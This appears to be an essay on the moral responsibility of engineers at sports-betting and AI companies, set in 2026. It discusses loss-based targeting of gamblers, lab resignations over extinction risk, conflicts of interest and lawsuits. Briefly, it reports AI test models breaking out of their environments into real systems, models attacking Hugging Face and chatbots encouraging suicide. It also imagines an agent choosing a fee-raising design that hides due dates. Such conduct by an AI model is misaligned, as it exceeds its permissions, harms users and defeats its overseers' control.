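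But a model this weak is good enough for deciding who should stop getting free bets. The 9,700 people flagged by mistake would miss some promotions, while 1,800 people in trouble would face fewer temptations. The company would bear most of the cost. DraftKings doesn't seem to have needed much more certainty from the elasticity model, which only had to predict spending well enough to make promotions profitable.

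Targeting also changes who is affected, because a model that ranks customers by expected losses can pick out addicted people even if nobody designed it to. Suppose the same company sends bonuses to the 10,000 customers with the highest expected losses, and 1,800 of the 3,000 problem gamblers are among them. Problem gamblers would then be 18 per cent of the people receiving bonuses, compared with 3 per cent of all customers. These figures are invented, and the real proportion could be lower, since rich customers who lose large sums at blackjack for fun would also rank highly. An engineer who builds such a ranking should still want to know the proportion before any offers are sent.

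### Betting like a problem gambler

A week after the *Times* article, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published a test of DraftKings' safeguards. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how Pearson imitated a compulsive gambler for ten weeks and lost $10,000. About a week in, he lost $1,800 in one night by raising his bets to win back his losses, a classic sign of a gambling problem. The next day DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme. The first safety message he saw was required by law and unrelated to how he was betting. He kept receiving promotions even after he turned on tools meant to slow his betting.

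This was one account, and DraftKings could fairly say that a week is a short time to tell an addict from an enthusiast. But the company could have waited longer before offering him rewards.

Pearson, Simani and Park (2026), in *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings*, describe Joe Early, a customer who bet more than $1 million over two years and lost more than $100,000, along with his home and his jobs. He lost roughly 10 per cent of what he bet, close to the national average, so he was ruined by how much he bet, which VIP perks encourage, and not by unusually bad luck or poor picks. DraftKings said it had sent him hundreds of messages about responsible gambling. Early did not remember any of them interrupting his betting, and offered one possible reason: "You're getting pummeled with promos at the same time."

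FanDuel, the other leading company, has faced similar accusations. A former employee told CBS News, in *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans*, that the company used customer data to tempt back people who were taking a break. He said colleagues would admit they knew what they should do but say "we don't want to slow them down from placing a bet".

FanDuel's *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko’s Request for Information* (2026), written a month earlier, gives a very different account. Customers can limit their deposits, bets, losses and time. A machine-learning system flags unusually large deposits and, for the largest, makes the customer lower the amount or set a limit. Staff who look after VIPs earn a salary that doesn't depend on how much their customers bet. The company says it never contacts anyone who has taken a formal timeout.

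Both accounts could be true, because a customer can stop betting for three weeks without taking a formal timeout. The lawmakers had asked FanDuel whether it ever aimed VIP perks at people who were losing or cutting back, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026). In its letter, FanDuel described its safeguards at length but did not answer yes or no. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the lawmakers called the response "misleading and incomplete".

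Regulators have started to act on the DraftKings reports. *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) reports that Louisiana gave the company a four-month permit instead of renewing its five-year licence, and that Ohio proposed limiting advertisements to people who use responsible gambling tools. Maine has no rule on AI in gambling (Tupikova, 2026, *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*), so engineers there can learn little from a targeting model being legal.

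### The industry's case

Adults have a right to spend their money in ways other people think foolish. Kalani told reporters that customers who lose money are buying entertainment, and so did Joe Maloney, who heads an industry group. A person who spends $104 a year on football bets may enjoy it more than a concert, and people don't think a concert hall robs its audience by selling tickets. DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, says most bettors know they are likely to lose in the long run (Dyos, 2025, *More Americans see gambling on sports as an investment tool*).

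FanDuel also argues that licensed companies replace illegal ones. Unlicensed operators may refuse to pay winners and have no reason to honor a customer's request to be locked out. Some heavy gamblers would be worse off if strict rules drove them to these operators. But legal companies advertise heavily and probably attract people who would never have looked for an illegal bookmaker.

These are good reasons to let companies offer bets, and for an engineer to consider the work acceptable. They are much weaker reasons to send bonuses to the customers who are expected to lose the most. A licensed company could compete with illegal ones and still stop sending free bets to people who show signs of addiction. The entertainment argument, as Kalani put it, is about customers who are "betting within their means", so a company that uses it should try to find out who they are.

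### When does consent relieve the designer?

Consent can change whether an act is wrong. A boxer who agrees to a match has no complaint about being punched, though he would if his opponent had hidden a horseshoe in the glove. If customers' consent is valid, the engineer has a justification as well as an excuse, because the engineer did not take part in a wrong.

People can consent only to what they understand. A roulette player can count the 38 pockets on an American wheel and work out the odds, but a slot player can't see the virtual reel and may believe the jackpot nearly came up. Someone who accepts a free bet may know that the house usually wins but not that they got the offer because a model predicted they would lose. Robins's point about bettors' knowledge covers only the fact that the house usually wins.

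Consent must also be voluntary enough for what is at stake. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg argued that voluntariness comes in degrees, and that the graver and less reversible the risk, the more voluntary a choice should be before others treat it as settled. Hardly anyone needs protection from a $5 bet, but the standard should be higher when the stake is Joe Early's house.

Psychiatrists diagnose gambling disorder partly by repeated failed attempts to cut down. A person who keeps making these attempts wants both to gamble and to gamble less, and a promotion appeals to the wish they are trying to resist. Someone who sets a deposit limit on Monday, when they are calm, has given the company good evidence of what they want. If they accept a bonus it offers on Saturday night, the company can say they agreed, but it helped bring about that agreement by working against their earlier decision.

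Robins has said that "there is some onus on the individual". 

The remark reported in *DraftKings CEO rebuffs argument that AI could make sports betting more addictive* (Burleigh, 2024) is fair but incomplete. Addiction does not abolish choice. The psychologist Gene Heyman has argued that addicted people still respond to costs and rewards, and that many eventually stop without treatment. So a problem gambler may well deserve some of the blame for losing the family's savings, but that does not reduce the engineer's share.

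Mill thought the strongest argument against gambling houses was that people should make up their own minds, free from "persons who stimulate their inclinations for interested purposes of their own". A shop that sells whisky to adults is not to blame for every customer who drinks too much. But if it starts posting free miniature bottles to customers who have begun buying a bottle a day, it wrongs them by taking advantage of them, even though they could pour the whisky down the sink. An engineer can be complicit in that kind of wrong.

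### Four jobs at one company

The same company may employ engineers whose work deserves very different judgements. The table applies the argument about consent to four jobs.

| Job | What customers plausibly accept | What the engineer has most to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Moving their own money in and out | Making it easy to bet borrowed money, or hard to withdraw winnings |
| Game design | Losing at the stated odds | Wrong odds, or displays that misrepresent them |
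| Loss-based targeting | Getting some advertising | Sending offers to people because they are likely to lose |
| Harm detection | Some monitoring of their betting | Missed cases, false alarms and misuse of the scores |

The payments engineer is usually in much the same position as the maintainer at the lending company. People who bet $20 a week use the same deposit button as addicts. But the details can matter a lot. In July 2025 Massachusetts fined DraftKings $450,000 for illegally accepting over $83,000 from credit cards, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee. An engineer who lets customers cancel a withdrawal during a two-day wait for the money also gives them two days to lose it. Britain has banned that feature since 2021.

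Game designers have a particular duty to get the mathematics right, because players can't check it. Front Office Sports reports that 522 people in Connecticut played one of DraftKings' online slots more than 20,000 times without a payout. When one of them, a VIP, sent DraftKings a video of his losing streak, the company froze his account and referred him to an addiction hotline. DraftKings eventually found a computer fault and returned $23,909 to players.

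The fault seems to have been unintentional, but somebody should have noticed it. If a slot is meant to pay something on one spin in four, the chance of 50 losses in a row is less than one in a million, so a simple automatic check would have caught the fault almost at once. A designer who gets the odds right and displays them honestly has a fairly good defence based on consent. That defence gets weaker if the designer speeds up the game or adds near misses to keep people playing longer than they meant to.

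Loss-based targeting is the hardest of the four jobs to defend. The engineer's work helps select who receives the offers, so it is much closer to the harm than building a deposit button is. The engineer also has the data that would show who is chasing losses. To do the job responsibly, the engineer could have the model exclude anyone who has set a limit, taken a break or sharply increased their bets, and could measure how many problem gamblers still receive offers.

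If managers forbid such protections, as two former DraftKings employees said theirs did, the engineer can no longer claim ignorance. An engineer who kept improving the model after that would be knowingly helping to take advantage of people, and the higher wages that gambling companies tend to pay would not excuse it. Someone who only tested the model would be less responsible than the person who proposed it or the manager who refused the protections. Telling the public afterwards, as Butts did, is a way for engineers to account for their part in the work, though it doesn't undo what they contributed.

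An engineer who builds a harm-detection model is trying to prevent harm, and isn't to blame if managers decide not to use it. Shannin's team could hardly have forced DraftKings to use theirs. Engineers in that position should at least ask for the reasons in writing, and should object if the company keeps citing their work as proof that it protects customers.

Engineers who build models to detect problem gambling also need to control who can see the results. A list of customers who are losing control of their gambling is almost the same as a list of customers who will spend the most if somebody sends them a free bet. If the marketing team can open that list, a model built to protect those people could help the company find them.

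## Should engineers build AI that they or others think dangerous?

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence say that it could kill everyone, and they keep building it. Gambling executives, by contrast, defend their product as entertainment that most customers can afford. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher already put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent.

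These people mainly fear losing control of AI. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alignment is the work of getting such a system to do what its makers intend. A misaligned superintelligence might pursue other aims and be too capable for anyone to stop. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems, although nobody had asked them to.

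The recruit at the lending company knew that borrowers would lose $30 each. An engineer at an AI company has to decide whether to take part without knowing if the work will help cure diseases or help end the human species.

### Three resignations, and a researcher who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but raced anyway because they trusted themselves more than they trusted their rivals.

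Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon also told the news site Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His complaint was partly a prediction that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners.

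Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He kept his job. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree on most of the facts but to disagree on what an engineer should do about them.

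Two researchers had left in February for other reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote to colleagues that they "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said AI was only one of several connected crises that put the world in peril, and that he hoped to study poetry. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore calls the letter painfully short of specifics.

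Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on the same day because it had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, also published by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she wrote that advertising is not wrong in itself, but that advertisers could use people's conversations with the chatbot to manipulate them. People had told it about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had no ulterior purpose. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that later ones would not, because the company was giving itself "strong incentives to override its own rules". She proposed alternatives, including an independent board with binding power over how the company uses conversations.

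Tech Brew's *One exit after another* treats the February departures as part of a single pattern in which people responsible for safety leave over ethical concerns. But their reasons lead to different conclusions. An engineer who agrees with Hitzig could refuse to work on advertising and take another job at OpenAI, while one who agrees with Coxon would object to nearly every job there that makes the models more capable. Sharma's letter offers other engineers little guidance.

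### The case for leaving

Most jobs at a leading AI company help it build more powerful systems sooner. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts sales, marketing and human resources among these jobs, as well as research. If nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, an engineer who speeds up its development leaves less time to find out. Progress at one company can also make its rivals hurry.

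Critics argue that safety researchers are not exempt, because their presence makes a dangerous company look careful, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter laws. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took this worry seriously when he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains that he published his reservations partly so that people would not read his move as a full endorsement. The criticism applies better to safety staff who keep their doubts to themselves, because a company gains little respectability from staff who speak as openly as Hubinger did.

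The most serious argument for leaving is that the public, unlike people who bet on football, never agreed to the risk. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose a risk of extinction on every living person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may normally impose on members of the public for the benefit of society. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, or roughly a hundred times that limit.

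A government has not accepted a risk just because it hasn't yet passed a law against it, as the *Titanic*'s lifeboats showed. This is one reply to people who might defend the work on the grounds that elected governments know about the danger and have allowed it to continue. American politicians have begun to discuss the issue, with Senator Bernie Sanders proposing a ban on superintelligent models and President Trump stressing the importance of staying ahead of China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Another reply is that about 96 per cent of the people in danger live outside the United States and cannot vote there.

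### The case for staying

The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges its readers to quit. One commenter put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50 per cent but still advised them to stay, arguing that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making models more powerful and would care much less about the danger.

80,000 Hours finds it a weak argument that someone else will do the work if one engineer refuses, partly because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent. An engineer who turns down a pretraining job may therefore slow the work a little. The argument is more persuasive for safety jobs, because if an engineer who would have looked for dangers turns one down, someone who doubts those dangers might take it.

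Companies make the same argument about one another. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. He notes that some competitors seem ready to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a company that stopped alone might accomplish nothing. He also describes a bad version of the argument, in which wanting to be part of the action leads people to say that superintelligence will be built anyway.

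One way to tell the two versions apart is to check whether people who say they would stop if everybody did are trying to make that happen. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. An engineer who blames the AI race but opposes any rule that might end it has a much weaker excuse.

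Safety researchers also have practical reasons to work inside a company, where they can study the strongest models with more computing power and better information than outsiders have. Preventing thieves from stealing a model is probably useful even at a reckless company. But safety work can speed up the AI race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several, made models easier to control and also much better products.

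The companies justify their work by its benefits. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which presents itself as more cautious, says it acts to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Both companies hope that stronger models will help make later ones safe. Better medicine alone could save many millions of lives. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks such benefits do not yet justify building superintelligence, because even people who care only about themselves would do better to wait a few years for safer methods.

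The advice from 80,000 Hours is "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and security, and recommends against most others unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. It also tells people to keep friends and savings outside the company and to be ready to quit. It has since announced, in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), that it will no longer list senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. Its *What should you do next?* tells people at AI companies that they have rare influence, which "may disappear soon".

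Being ready to quit means little if an engineer has no idea when to do it. In an interview, Holden Karnofsky was asked what would make him pause if he ran an AI company. He said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade others to act. This leaves a lot to judgement, but it is more useful than a general promise to be careful because colleagues can hold him to it. Joseph Rotblat could leave the atomic bomb project when he did because he knew why he had joined.

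### People who think the danger is exaggerated

Many informed people reject the idea that AI threatens human survival. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity, which changed society over decades while people adapted to it. They thought drastic measures to prevent a speculative catastrophe could do more harm than good. Others suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, because it makes the product seem powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he gave up shares to make it.

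Other critics think the subject distracts people from harm that is already happening. In 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues answered a call for a pause in AI development by pointing to exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* similarly gave more weight to the "real and imminent" danger Hitzig warned of than to the crisis Sharma left unnamed.

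If these critics are right, engineers should judge an AI job as they would any other, by what the product does to the people who use it. An engineer could in good conscience build software that reads X-rays and refuse to build software that manipulates lonely teenagers. The break-outs of 2026 make it harder to call loss of control purely speculative, though they are little evidence of how likely extinction is. People can worry about both loss of control and harm to users. A company that rushes out a chatbot without testing what it tells suicidal users is unlikely to take more care with a superintelligence.

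### How two engineers can follow one rule and disagree

Suppose an AI company offers Nadia and Paul jobs on its safety team. Both think a person should take such a job only if they expect it to prevent more deaths than it causes. They agree that powerful AI would save 20 million lives a year through better medicine, that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that an extra year of preparation would remove a twentieth of the risk of catastrophe. They also agree that one more employee brings powerful AI forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes.

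In this example, where all the numbers are invented, Nadia estimates the risk from AI at 20 per cent and Paul at 2 per cent. Each expects their own research to remove a millionth of that risk. By Nadia's estimate, losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point of risk, or 80 million expected deaths, and a ten-thousandth of that is 8,000 deaths.

| Expected lives | Paul (2% risk) | Nadia (20% risk) | Nadia, if her research achieves ten times as much |
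|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by earlier medicine | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Lost through less preparation | 800 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Saved by their research | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Total | 1,360 saved | 4,400 lost | 10,000 saved |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse | Accept |

So an engineer who fears AI can have the strongest reason to join an AI company, provided she thinks she can help. An engineer who shared Nadia's fears but worked on pretraining, as Coxon did, would have no safety research to count in her favor, and her work would cause 6,000 expected deaths.

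Modest changes in assumptions would reverse both decisions. Nadia would accept if she guessed that her research would remove four millionths of the risk rather than one millionth, and nobody can measure that effect so precisely. Paul would refuse if he also counted the people who would never be born, and so treated a catastrophe as four times as bad as the deaths alone. The rule they share also ignores consent, so even a correct calculation would not show that anyone had a right to take the risk on other people's behalf.

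### When is an honest mistake an excuse?

If Paul turns out to be wrong, he can say that he sincerely believed the risk was small. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The shipowner doubts that it is safe, but talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many storms it has survived. He watches it leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance money when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

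Paul therefore has an excuse only if he looked for evidence against his view, including the opinions of people who know the subject, and took it seriously. If one colleague puts the risk at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, giving them equal weight yields about 5 per cent, which is half the higher estimate but fifty times the lower one. He needn't give them equal weight, since otherwise anyone could stop any project by naming a frightening number. But he needs a better reason for discounting the higher estimate than disliking its implications.

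Hubinger could not plead ignorance, because he has said publicly that he thinks the risk is above 10 per cent. He needs a justification, presumably that his work makes a catastrophe less likely than it would be without him. A colleague who has never thought about extinction, despite working a few desks away from people warning of it, is negligent, so expecting a justification from Hubinger does not punish him for his candour. Candour is also useful because it lets other people check the reasoning and object to it.

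The larger an engineer's part in building an AI, the less they are excused by sincerely disagreeing with people who think it dangerous. A new graduate who maintains the company's payroll software may reasonably rely on others' judgement about superintelligence, but an engineer who decides whether a model is safe enough to release can't reasonably do so, because other people rely on that engineer's judgement.

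### Should shareholders distrust their own estimates?

Clifford's shipowner was deciding whether his own ship was safe. Many AI engineers are in a similar position, because much of their pay is in shares. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of a company's shares, and a pause in development would halve the share price. An engineer who recommended the pause would stand to lose $2 million, a hundred times the extra annual salary that tempted the recruit.

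Coxon avoided some of this pressure by leaving early. Anthropic's shares vest, or become an employee's property, only after six months, and Mills reports that Coxon left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

Carlsmith's readers argued about whether he should accept shares. One thought that people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if they decide it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions, and that they had never consciously thought about it when arguing for something costly to the company. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Some thought friends and colleagues were a stronger source of bias than money. That may be true, but it doesn't justify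 adding a financial bias.

Carlsmith decided to take the shares for now, citing their value for charity but also his own security, his freedom and perhaps children. He plans to live so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. This plan is sensible, and he is more candid about his pay than most people are. He still has a conflict of interest, and would have one even if he promised to give everything away, since someone who hopes to fund a hospital with the shares still wants them to be valuable.

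Such an engineer should distrust an estimate most when a small change in it would reverse a profitable decision. If Nadia owned $4 million of shares and then concluded that her research was four times as useful as she had thought, she ought to ask someone with no stake in the company to check her estimate. It would also help to write down in advance what evidence would make her leave. Companies could do more than individual engineers can. Carlsmith mentions the possibility of replacing safety staff's shares with cash of equal value.

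### Whom do the lawsuits name?

In June 2026 Florida sued five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and aided mass shooters (*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, 2026). Florida asked the court to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into production. The state still has to prove these accusations.

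Private plaintiffs have mostly sued the same targets. The wrongful-death suit *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* all name OpenAI companies and Altman, but no engineers. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, also sued "John Doe Employees 1-10", a placeholder that lets plaintiffs add real names if they discover who did what.

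No court seems to have held an individual engineer liable for harm from a chatbot. In the closest case, a mother sued the companion service Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, over her teenage son's death. Both founders were engineers who had worked at Google. The judge let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a court decided whether the founders were liable.

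Plaintiffs have practical reasons not to sue ordinary engineers. Companies have more money, and product liability law applies mainly to whoever makes or sells the product. California also requires employers to cover most losses their employees incur by doing their jobs, unless the employee was following an order they believed was unlawful. So the fact that an engineer wasn't sued is weak evidence of what that engineer deserves.

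An engineer's responsibility for harm depends on what they know and how much they contribute to it. Suppose an engineer trains a chatbot to give whatever answers keep people talking longest, and the data show that many of the longest conversations are with people in despair. If the engineer carries on without telling anyone or adding protections, they are in much the same position as someone who sends free bets to gambling addicts. An engineer who made the same chatbot translate more accurately is far less responsible. Someone who warned managers about the despairing users, and stopped improving the feature when the managers did nothing, is less responsible still.

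### Who answers for code that AI wrote?

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. Suppose the lending company also uses AI this way. The recruit tells an AI agent to "increase fee revenue from the payment screen", and by the next morning the agent has tested 400 designs and chosen one that hides the due date. The recruit wrote none of the code, and neither the recruit nor the managers thought of hiding anything.

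The AI system could produce an explanation, but it cannot usefully be held accountable because it has no money to repay the borrowers and no licence to lose. Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability in 1996, when computers did much less. The recruit chose the goal, and anyone should expect a system that tries hundreds of ways to raise late fees to find some that make people pay late. Releasing the result without looking at it is therefore negligent. If the recruit looks at it, understands it and releases it anyway, the excuse is no better than it was when 20 engineers wrote the code by hand.

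Since January 2026, California law has barred people and companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over its oversight and safeguards (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

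Within a company, approving code should make someone fully responsible for it only if they had time to check it. Courts held the engineers of the Hyatt Regency walkways responsible because sealing the drawings meant accepting responsibility for them. But suppose an AI system produces 20,000 lines of code a day and an engineer can read only 2,000 carefully. An engineer who approves all of it approves 90 per cent unread. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Most of the blame should go to the managers who set the pace, though the engineer should say plainly that most of the code is going unread.

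Automated research is harder to supervise, because an AI system may help to train its own successor and people may not understand all of its work. People still decide how much computing power the system gets, what it may change without permission and when to shut it down. These are engineering decisions, and the people who make them are responsible for them. Coxon feared that companies under pressure would "skip steps in the oversight process", and an engineer who agrees to skip one remains responsible for what follows.

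Automation also makes engineers' refusals less effective. A company that needs 20 people to write its software has to listen if five of them object. If it needs only two people and many AI agents, it can quickly replace anyone who objects. Engineers who think their company is building something dangerous therefore have a reason to press for limits while it still depends on them.
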